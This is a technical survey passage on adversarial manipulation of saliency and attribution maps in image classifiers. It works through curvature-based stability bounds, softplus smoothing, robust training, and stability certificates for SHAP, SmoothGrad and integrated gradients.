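For a smooth network, the 2018 local Lipschitz estimate for a plain gradient map approaches the largest singular value of the Hessian $H$ as the search radius shrinks.

A gradient map can be unstable only if the model is nonlinear. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so its Hessian is zero and no attack can change its gradient map, even though many tiny input changes can add up to a wrong prediction.

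### What makes the gradient turn

Ghorbani and colleagues began with a single set of weights followed by a nonlinear function $g$, so that $S = g(w \cdot x)$. The relative change in each feature's gradient is then approximately

$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\;(w \cdot \delta)$$

If an attacker moves every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. When $w$ has length 1 and all $n$ entries have the same size, this equals $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, that is 0.39 for a CIFAR-10 image and 2.7 for an ImageNet image. An attacker therefore has more influence over the gradient when the input has more values, for the same reason that the attacker has more influence over the prediction.

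This model is too simple to explain the attacks, however, because every feature's score changes by the same factor. When the scores are scaled to add up to 1, the map is $|w_i| / \sum_j |w_j|$ wherever the gradient isn't zero, so an attacker can't change one feature's importance relative to another's.

With several hidden units, the gradient can change direction. If $S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, then

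$$\nabla S(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j \cdot x)\, w_j$$

Moving the input changes how much each $w_j$ contributes to this mixture. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the $w_j$ are perpendicular to one another and compare the direction in which the score rises fastest with the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. The first is the gradient itself, which mixes all the $w_j$. The second is the single $w_k$ with the largest value of $|v_k\, g''(w_k \cdot x)|\,\|w_k\|^2$. The two directions are the same only if the whole gradient comes from one unit. They give $g' = g''$ as the exception, but the gradient is still a mixture in that case. If 100 units contribute equally, the angle between the two directions is about 84 degrees.

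Ghorbani and colleagues also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network retrained with softplus in place of the ReLU. They concluded that the direction that most changes the explanation can be perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction. This helps explain how an attack can rearrange a map while barely affecting the score. However, two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the finding suggests only that these two directions are largely unrelated.

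### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker a more ambitious goal. Ghorbani and colleagues' targeted attack had moved importance into a chosen region, while the new attack tried to reproduce an entire target map $h^t$. It uses gradient descent to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

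where $h$ is the explanation, $g$ now stands for the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second term. As in the later AttaXAI attack, the loss has no term for the size of the image change, so Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards how similar the altered images were to the originals.

As in the 2017 attacks, the search used softplus in place of the ReLU, here with a parameter $\beta$ that sets how sharp the bend is:

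$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Softplus with a large $\beta$ is close to the ReLU. For every method except LRP, Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search, then tested the resulting images on the original ReLU network.

They attacked six explanation methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. For each method, they ran 100 attacks on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. Each attack took two random photographs and altered one, typically over 1,500 steps, to make its explanation map match the other's.

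The new maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods, and the altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001 for every method. Attacks on plain gradient maps gave similar results on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and an attack on LRP also worked on CIFAR-10 images.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that an attacker can impose an arbitrary map. The 100 targets per method don't fully test this claim, because they were all maps of other photographs, which the same network produces naturally. A separate demonstration is more convincing, because its target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated" and the sentence appeared in the map.

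Ju and colleagues later objected that an unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning. The objection is weaker here because every class also kept almost the same probability, which would be less likely if the classifier had switched to different evidence. Such a switch is still possible, since different intermediate computations can lead to the same output.

### Moving along a surface of constant output

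All the inputs with the same output form a surface, much as points at the same altitude form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. An attack that keeps the output constant moves the input along the surface, and the gradient changes direction as the surface bends.

Curvature measures how much the perpendicular to a curve or surface turns per unit of distance moved along it. A circle of radius $r$ has a curvature of $1/r$. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 turns the perpendicular by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, while the same step along a circle of radius 0.1 turns it by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. A surface in many dimensions can bend by different amounts in different directions. Dombrowski and colleagues use the largest of these curvatures, $\lambda_{\max}$, to put an upper bound on how much the explanation map can change.

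Their theorem applies to the normalised gradient, $h(x) = \nabla g(x) / \|\nabla g(x)\|$, where $g$ is the score of the winning class. Dividing by the length leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. For two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface of a softplus network,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path between the points that stays on the surface, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights. The proof has four steps:

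1. The slope of softplus is never more than 1, and its second derivative is never more than $\beta/4$. Combined with the sizes of the weights, this limits the Hessian to $\beta$ times a constant.
2. On the surface, the curvature is the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient.
3. The theorem assumes that this length never falls below some positive number in the neighbourhood, so the curvature is at most $\beta C$.
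4. Adding up the turns along the shortest path gives the limit on the total change.

Under the theorem, two nearly identical images can have very different maps if the surface bends sharply between them, or if it folds so that the path along it is much longer than the straight line.

The theorem helps identify what to reduce to make explanations more stable, but its numerical guarantee is nearly useless for large networks. The constant $C$ contains products of the layers' weight norms, so it is loose for the same reason as the 2013 Lipschitz bound, whose product for AlexNet was about 790,000. Two vectors of length 1 differ by at most 2, so with $C$ equal to that product and $\beta = 1$, the theorem rules out no difference between them once the path is longer than 0.0000025.

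### A worked example with the larger of two numbers

The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is simple enough to check by hand. Its gradient flips, as the minimum function's did earlier. It is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). The two points are about 0.014 apart, and the output is 1.00 at both.

The inputs with an output of 1 form a right-angled corner. The path along it goes from (1.00, 0.99) up to (1.00, 1.00) and then left to (0.99, 1.00), a distance of 0.02. The gradient is constant along each straight edge and turns by 90 degrees at the corner, where the curvature is infinite.

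A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Replacing the ReLU with softplus rounds off the corner, and the gradient becomes $(s,\, 1-s)$ with

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)}}$$

| Activation | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Output at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | 1.003 |
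| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 1.064 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 1.688 |

The largest curvature of this function is $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 1$, the theorem bounds the change in the normalised gradient by about $0.707 \times 0.0141 = 0.010$, which matches the actual change to three decimal places. The bound can therefore be very tight when the exact curvature is available. In large networks, it is loose mostly because the curvature is estimated from the weights.

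Smoothing makes the explanation more stable but less faithful to the original function. At (1.00, 0.99) with $\beta = 1$, the smoothed function gives 1.688 instead of 1.00, so it no longer approximates the maximum well. The map at that point gives $x_2$ almost half of the importance, which is correct for the smoothed function, but raising $x_2$ by 0.005 would not change the original output.

Averaging over random noise gives the same numbers. Suppose the difference $x_1 - x_2$ receives noise from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like a Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about $1.8/\beta$. Then $s$ is the share of noisy copies in which $x_1$ is the larger number. With $\beta = 1$, $x_1$ is larger in 50.25% of copies, which have the gradient (1, 0), while the other 49.75% have (0, 1). The smoothed map is the average of these gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues derived the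 same link for a single ReLU unit, where softplus smoothing is equivalent to SmoothGrad with an unlimited number of copies. For deeper networks, they found only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

### Testing softplus smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues used the theorem to design a defence they call $\beta$-smoothing. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, but the explanation comes from a copy that has the same weights and uses softplus instead of ReLU. A $\beta$ of about 1 worked well. Gradually lowering $\beta$ on manipulated images recovered maps similar to the original explanations for all six methods.

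An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, so the paper also tested such attacks, with $\beta = 0.8$. They reproduced the target maps less closely than attacks on the unsmoothed methods did. SmoothGrad gave about the same protection, but it needs a forward and backward pass for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies, while $\beta$-smoothing needs only one forward and backward pass.

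This comparison may overstate how well the defence works. According to the supplement, five of the six attacks on smoothed maps ran for at most 500 steps, while five of the six attacks on ordinary maps ran for 1,500. But the attacks on smoothed maps changed the images by similar or larger amounts, so the shorter runs do not seem to have limited them much.

In the experiment, reducing curvature made the maps harder to manipulate, which is evidence that curvature contributes to unstable explanations. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of curvature, because lowering $\beta$ also changes the function that the map explains. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore call large curvature "one important culprit".

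### Beyond softplus networks and constant outputs

The theorem does not cover the ReLU networks that the attacks fooled. As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and the limit $\beta C$ goes to infinity. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by counting kinks, the points on the path where a ReLU unit switches on or off. If $K$ is the number of kinks and $P$ is the product of the layers' weight norms, their theorem for a path of constant output gives

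$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x_{\text{adv}})\|^2 \le K P^2$$

This adds very little. No gradient of such a network can be longer than $P$, so two gradients can differ by at most $2P$, and the squared difference is at most $4P^2$. The new limit is lower only if the path has three kinks or fewer. In a network with millions of ReLU units, even a short path probably has many more.

The 2019 theorem requires the two outputs to be exactly equal, but real attacks only keep them close. Dombrowski and colleagues removed this restriction in 2020. They showed that the plain gradient of a smooth network changes by at most the largest size of the Hessian times the length of any path between the two inputs. The path can be a straight line, so the result also covers attacks that preserve only the label. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) similarly bounds the change relative to the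 gradient's length, which allows a fairer comparison between networks whose scores differ in size.

A small $\beta$ alone does not guarantee a stable map. Dombrowski and colleagues show that any softplus network with $\beta = 10$ has an exact equivalent with $\beta = 1$. The conversion multiplies the first layer's weights by 10, divides the last layer's weights by 10 and adjusts the biases. Both networks compute the same function and have the same gradient maps, so the constant $C$ must be 10 times larger for the network with $\beta = 1$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore reduces the limit only if the weights stay about the same size. $\beta$-smoothing keeps the weights fixed, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that the weights also stayed about the same size when they trained networks from scratch with different values of $\beta$.

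### Other explanation methods

The theorem also covers only the gradient, although the attacks worked on six methods. Dombrowski and colleagues expected similar results to hold for methods such as LRP but left the proof to future work.

Random noise changes the maps from some of these methods much more than those from others. An experiment in the 2020 paper added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. For an ordinary ReLU network, the average correlation between the maps before and after adding noise was 0.32 for the plain gradient, 0.53 for integrated gradients and 0.91 for LRP. The 2019 attack had redirected LRP maps too, so stability under random noise is weak evidence that a method can withstand a deliberate attack.

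For integrated gradients, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives a limit for a model with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is now the activation function. If the input moves from $x$ to $x'$ and the baseline is $u$, the change in the scores is at most

$$\left(\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\right)\|x'-x\|$$

The second term depends on curvature, as it does for the plain gradient. The first depends on the slope and remains even if the model is linear. Integrated gradients multiply a linear model's weights by the input's distance from the baseline, so the correct scores change when the input moves, even though the plain gradient map stays constant.

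Researchers still treat curvature as the main reason that gradient maps are sensitive. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) start from this assumption in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* but argue that it fails for attention-based explanations. A transformer's attention layers assign weights to patches of an image or words of a text, and some methods present these weights as the explanation. Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a layer that can only spread them almost evenly can change them only slightly, while a layer that can concentrate them on one patch can also move them to another.

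Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a limit based on how concentrated the weights can become. This limit applies to input changes of any size, so it does not show how far a small change would move the weights. They also doubt that smoother activations would help vision transformers much, because these models already use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

### How a 2026 taxonomy restates the result

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, combines the work of Ghorbani and Dombrowski into one numbered result about ReLU networks. It claims that, for typical inputs, some change of size at most $\varepsilon$ alters the output by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ but alters the attribution map substantially. The taxonomy cites the constructions in the two earlier papers rather than giving its own proof.

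Those papers support the claim with experiments. Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem does not prove it, because it limits how much a map can change in a softplus network and does not show that a large change exists in a ReLU network. The condition on the output is also weak, because a fixed ReLU network has a maximum slope, so any input change of size $\varepsilon$, even one that flips the label, alters the output by at most that slope times $\varepsilon$. The 2019 attacks met a much stricter standard by keeping the median output change near 0.001.

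The taxonomy's explanation that the attribution is constant within each linear piece of the network is correct for the plain gradient, but gradient times input varies within a piece because the input changes. The taxonomy also lists Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the activations of a late convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients. Neither Ghorbani and colleagues nor Dombrowski and colleagues tested Grad-CAM.

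## Methods that make explanations more stable (from 2018)

Researchers have adapted the main methods of defending predictions to protect explanations as well. Some retrain the network so that its explanations vary less between similar inputs. Others average the explanation over noisy copies of the input, or prove that a minimum number of the top-ranked features will stay top-ranked under an attack. Retraining can reduce the network's accuracy. Averaging leaves the network unchanged but can make the explanation describe it less accurately.

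### Clearer maps from robust networks

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have clearer gradient maps than ordinary ones, with shapes from the picture visible in the map. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, traced this to the distance between an image and the decision boundary. They measure how well the gradient of the winning score $S$ lines up with the image $x$:

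$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}$$

This alignment is the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. For a two-class linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$, it equals $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$, which is also the distance to the boundary. Such a classifier can be robust at an image only if its gradient points roughly in the direction of the image or opposite to it.

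If the score includes a constant, the alignment and the distance are no longer equal. For example, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$, the score is 10 and both are 2. Adding a constant of −5 halves the distance to 1 but leaves the alignment at 2.

ReLU networks have the same complication, because their biases add a constant to the score within each linear piece. Etmann and colleagues show that the distance to the boundary, estimated from the local linear approximation, is at most

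$$\alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

Here $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the winning score's lead over its closest competitor, $\alpha^\dagger$ is the alignment of that gradient with the image, and $\beta^\dagger$ is the biases' contribution to the lead. If the bias term is small, a robust network must have a well-aligned gradient. The usual map shows the gradient of the winning score alone, which may point in a different direction from $g^\dagger$, further weakening the connection between robustness and the map's alignment with the image.

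To test this, they trained networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss's input gradient. Stronger penalties made the networks more robust. They then estimated the distance to the boundary with three attacks on 1,000 validation images per network. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the bias terms began to make up a large part of the lead. For individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet, where the networks were much less linear.

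A saliency map can be clear without being stable, and a linear classifier's map is perfectly stable whether or not it resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues tested attacks on the predictions but not on the maps.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attacked the saliency maps of an adversarially trained network. They adapted Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack to an L2 budget and ran it on two small MNIST networks. On average, 58.5% of the pixels in the top quarter stayed there for the adversarially trained network, compared with 57.3% for the ordinary one. In this test, training against attacks on the label did almost nothing to protect the map.

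Adversarial training also reduces accuracy. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, report an ImageNet accuracy of 76.15% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56.25% for an adversarially trained one. For DenseNet-161 the figures are 77.14% and 66.12%. They also compared nine attribution methods on twelve networks. Gradient-based maps picked out the main object better when the network was robust, but Grad-CAM and methods that mask parts of the image showed no significant improvement.

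A map that highlights the object is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. Two more direct tests gave conflicting results. The robust networks scored better when the highest-ranked pixels were deleted, while the ordinary ones scored better when those pixels were inserted into a blank image. Nourelahi and colleagues found that both scores depend strongly on the network's confidence, which is lower after adversarial training, so neither test shows whether the maps became more faithful.

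The link between robustness and clear gradients may also work in reverse, with clearer gradients making networks more robust. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to have small gradients that match clear target maps, which made the networks' predictions harder to attack. The target maps came from a network that was already adversarially trained, so the method is not a practical defence, and some of the robustness may come from copying that network.

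### Training against changes in the map

Levine and colleagues had more success when they trained directly against attacks on the explanation. Their loss adds a penalty for any change in the map $I$:

$$\text{loss}(x, y) + \lambda\,\|I(x) - I(\tilde{x})\|_2^2$$

Training creates the altered image $\tilde{x}$ by attacking the map, and repeats the attack as the weights change, just as adversarial training repeats its attacks on the label. On MNIST, the overlap under attack rose to more than 80%, and accuracy fell only slightly even with a very large $\lambda$. The attacker had full access to the trained network but used the same algorithm that the network had trained against, so a different attack might do better. The method changes the network, but the map is still that network's exact gradient, so the explanation is no less faithful.

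Training this way requires second derivatives, which makes each update much slower. From 2019, other groups introduced penalties on changes in attribution or on curvature, but these have the same drawback. In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed getting a similar effect by raising the learning rate, which scales each weight update.

The reason is easiest to see for a single weight. Suppose that near a minimum the loss is $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature and $\theta$ is the weight's distance from the minimum. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

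$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta h)\,\theta$$

If the learning rate $\eta$ times the curvature $h$ is greater than 2, every step moves the weight further from the minimum, so training cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 rules out minima with a curvature above 20, and a rate of 0.2 rules out those above 10.

This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, but a gradient map depends on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because the first layer multiplies weights by input values. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the higher of two learning rates leads to lower expected input curvature if training is close to convergence, the loss has second derivatives, and a certain ratio of layer activations to weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises. ReLU networks do not strictly meet the second condition.

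They trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity in the table is the largest difference the attack found between two maps scaled to length 1, minus a penalty for changing the network's output. If the penalty is negligible, a sensitivity of 0.61 means the two maps are about 36 degrees apart, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | Vision transformer accuracy | Vision transformer sensitivity |
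|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The high learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty in roughly a quarter of the training time. (The paper calls this penalty explicit curvature regularisation, but it penalises the squared length of the gradient, as Etmann and colleagues' penalty did.) Both methods also improved accuracy, so the ordinary network may have been poorly tuned. Adversarial training helped far more here than in the 2019 MNIST experiment, although the two studies used different networks, data and measures of stability.

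Swapping softplus into the trained ResNet-50 gave perfectly stable maps but reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues' $\beta$-smoothing avoids this loss by using the softplus copy only for the maps. But if that copy does no better than guessing, its maps are poor evidence of how the original network works, and their stability is little more useful than that of a constant map.

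The attack in these tests uses each network's own gradients, but it may be too weak. It targets explanations of log-probabilities instead of raw scores, which gives even a ReLU network second derivatives that the attack can use. Those derivatives reflect only the curvature of the softmax, not the kinks in the ReLU. They also become very small when the network is confident, a problem that had made defensive distillation look robust. Mehrpanah and colleagues see an advantage in not having to replace the ReLU during the attack, but an attack through a copy of the network that uses softplus instead, like the one in 2017, would be a useful check.

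The benefit did not extend to explanations made from attention weights. Higher learning rates concentrated the attention on fewer patches, which made these explanations less stable. Removing the requirement that the attention weights add up to 1 restored the benefit with some activation functions, but a network modified this way cannot reuse the weights of an existing transformer.

### A stability bound for SHAP

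SHAP scores come from differences between outputs instead of derivatives, so their stability depends on the slope of the model and not directly on its curvature. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, turned this into a theorem. If a model $f$ with $d$ features has Lipschitz constant $L$, its SHAP scores $\phi$ satisfy

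$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

The score of feature $i$ is a weighted average of differences $f(\text{with } i) - f(\text{without } i)$. Moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ changes each of the two outputs by at most $L\|x - x'\|$, so it changes the score by at most twice that. Combining the changes in all $d$ scores into one L2 distance gives the factor $\sqrt{d}$.

For a table with 10 features, an $L$ of 0.5 and two records 0.1 apart, each score can change by at most 0.1 and the whole explanation by at most 0.32. For an image with 150,528 values, the limit for the whole explanation rises to 39. Each pixel's score could change by 0.1, which is far more than a typical pixel contributes, so the bound is of little use for images.

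Neural networks often have a very large Lipschitz constant because of a few steep places. Khan and colleagues therefore also state a version that only requires the model to satisfy the limit for most pairs of nearby data points. They call the share of nearby pairs with similar explanations the method's astuteness. SHAP also runs the model on inputs with features removed, so for this version to apply to SHAP, the model has to be smooth on those inputs too, even if they look nothing like the data.

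To test the idea, they trained a four-layer network with a weak, strong or no limit on each layer's Lipschitz constant. Nearby points had more similar explanations when the limit was stronger. They compared pairs of data points and did not search for harmful changes. Their test of the lower bound counted two points as nearby if they were closer than the median distance between training points, which includes about half of all pairs. A strong limit can also reduce accuracy, as heavy weight decay did in the 2013 experiments with linear models.

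A smooth model does not guarantee stable explanations from every method. For tabular data, LIME can sort each feature into bins before fitting its linear model. Two almost identical records on either side of a bin's edge can then get completely different explanations.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Without binning, LIME turns out to be closely related to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a continuous version of LIME that draws samples from the same Gaussian distribution and fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs. With unlimited samples, both methods give feature $i$ the same score:

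$$\frac{\text{cov}(a_i,\, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of the input. This is the usual formula for a regression slope, and a result known as Stein's lemma shows that it also equals the average gradient. The two methods therefore share a stability bound. If the gradient of $f$ is never longer than $G$, Agarwal and colleagues give the explanation a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\frac{G}{2\sigma}$$

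The bound falls as the noise grows and does not contain the number of features. The published constant of 1/2 is too small. The function $f(x) = |x|$ has a gradient of −1 or 1, so $G = 1$, but its SmoothGrad explanation has a slope of about $0.80/\sigma$ at zero, more than the $0.5/\sigma$ that the bound allows. Replacing 1/2 with $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, corrects the bound and leaves its dependence on $\sigma$ unchanged.

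For the same function, averaging can make the gradient less accurate. At $x = 1$ the correct gradient is 1, but as the noise increases, more of the copies fall below zero, where the gradient is −1, so the average drops.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Largest slope of the explanation | Score at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

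A moderate amount of noise makes this explanation much more stable, and the score still mostly describes the function near the input. But with a $\sigma$ of 10, the score at $x = 1$ is close to 0 and describes the function over a wide range instead.

For images, the corrected bound is informative only for very small changes. Two average gradients can never differ by more than $2G$, so the bound gives no information once the input change has an L2 norm above about $2.5\sigma$. With a typical $\sigma$ of 10% of the pixel range, this limit is 0.25. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 12.2.

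Agarwal and colleagues tested small neural networks on artificial data, company bankruptcies and online shopping. They compared the explanation of each test point with those of ten random neighbours. The noise they used had a standard deviation of 1, ten times the spread of the neighbours. They scaled the features of the real datasets to the same standard deviation, so the noise was as large as the typical variation between companies or shoppers, and each explanation covered a wide neighbourhood. The largest difference between explanations approached zero as the number of noisy copies grew. About 200 copies were enough for SmoothGrad, but Continuous LIME needed more.

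The neighbours were chosen at random, so this experiment does not show how SmoothGrad would perform against an attacker. Dombrowski and colleagues had targeted SmoothGrad maps in 2019 and found that they could be manipulated, though less easily than plain gradient maps.

### Changing the weights in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients already average along a path from a baseline to the image. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the path but change how each step's effect is divided among the pixels. At each step, the change in the output is shared out with weights

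$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. A low temperature gives most of the change to the pixels with the steepest gradients, while a high one spreads it almost evenly. Because the weights add up to 1, the final scores still add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline.

A small change to the input can change the scores by changing the output along the path or by changing the weights. Myana and colleagues prove an upper bound on each effect for models whose outputs and gradients have finite Lipschitz constants. The bound for the weights is proportional to $1/\tau$, so a higher temperature lowers it, but the bound for the output stays the same.

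They tested the method on eleven convolutional and transformer networks, using ImageNet and a dataset of pet photographs. They report that it is on average about 47 times as stable as the next best method, and up to four orders of magnitude more stable than integrated gradients. They also report that it locates objects about 24% better, with almost no extra computation. The stability figures would be most convincing if they held against an attacker who optimises the input against the new weights.

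On tests of faithfulness, the average lead was only 0.44%, and the scores overlapped heavily with those of the strongest competitor. These tests use only the order of the pixels, as Myana and colleagues point out, so they cannot detect a map that has become too even. SmoothGrad scored lowest on both tests that add pixels back in order of importance, for all six networks in the published table. The table includes only one noise level, so it does not show how much the noise contributed to these low scores.

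The new weights can make an explanation less faithful even for a simple model. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Integrated gradients correctly give scores of 2 and 0. With a temperature of 3, which Myana and colleagues recommend for several networks, the weights are 0.79 and 0.21 and the scores are about 1.58 and 0.42. $x_2$ gets about a fifth of the total score even though it has no effect on the output, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. At very high temperatures, both features would get a score of almost 1, however the model uses them.

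### Certificates for the top-ranked features

Levine and colleagues adapted the proof behind randomised smoothing to show how many of the top $K$ features must stay in the top $K$ after any change within an L2 budget $\rho$. Their method computes a map with scores between 0 and 1 for many noisy copies of the image and averages them. Write $\bar{h}_{[i]}$ for the $i$-th largest average score. At least $i$ of the top $K$ features are certain to remain if

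$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar{h}_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar{h}_{[2K-i]}$$

The left side lowers the $i$-th score by the largest amount that an attack could narrow the gap between two features' scores. The factor of 2 is needed because the attack may lower one score and raise another at the same time.

Suppose $K$ is 10 and we want to be sure that at least 6 features remain in the top 10. If only 5 remained, 5 new features would have to enter, and at least one of them would have to come from 15th place or lower and overtake one of the original top 6. The condition rules this out by comparing the 6th score with the 14th. If $\bar{h}_{[6]}$ is 0.8 and $\rho$ is a quarter of $\sigma$, the left side is 0.63, so the guarantee holds if the 14th score is 0.63 or less.

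The guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad was too weak to be useful on ImageNet photographs, so Levine and colleagues simplified the maps before averaging them. For each noisy copy, they set a fixed share of the highest scores, such as the top 10%, to 1 and the rest to 0. A pixel's average score is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks near the top, much as randomised smoothing counts votes for a label. This widens the gaps between scores but discards differences in importance among the highly ranked pixels.

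The guarantee also needs far more noisy copies. With $q$ copies and $n$ input values, the estimated averages are all within

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40n)}{2q}}$$

of the true ones with a probability of at least 95%. SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies give an error of 0.395 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, even before allowing for an attack. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduces the error to 0.031 but requires 8,192 gradient computations for each map.

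They obtained useful guarantees on 64 ImageNet photographs for a budget of 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This budget is so small that changing just one of the 150,528 values by 8/255 would exceed it. Cohen and colleagues' certificates for predictions covered changes of 0.5 or more, although they protect one label rather than the ranking of thousands of pixels.

The method was also tested against larger input changes on CIFAR-10, where an attack designed to disturb the averaged maps had less effect on it than on ordinary SmoothGrad. The attacker knew the method but not the exact network, and computed the changes on a separately trained softplus version, so a direct attack on the original network could be stronger. The researchers also tested a slightly relaxed version of the map, because the original's cut-off between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient.

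In the same experiment, averaging the squares of the gradients protected the maps about equally well with the same number of noisy copies. The certificate for that method was close to zero, so a weak certificate does not mean that an explanation is easy to manipulate.
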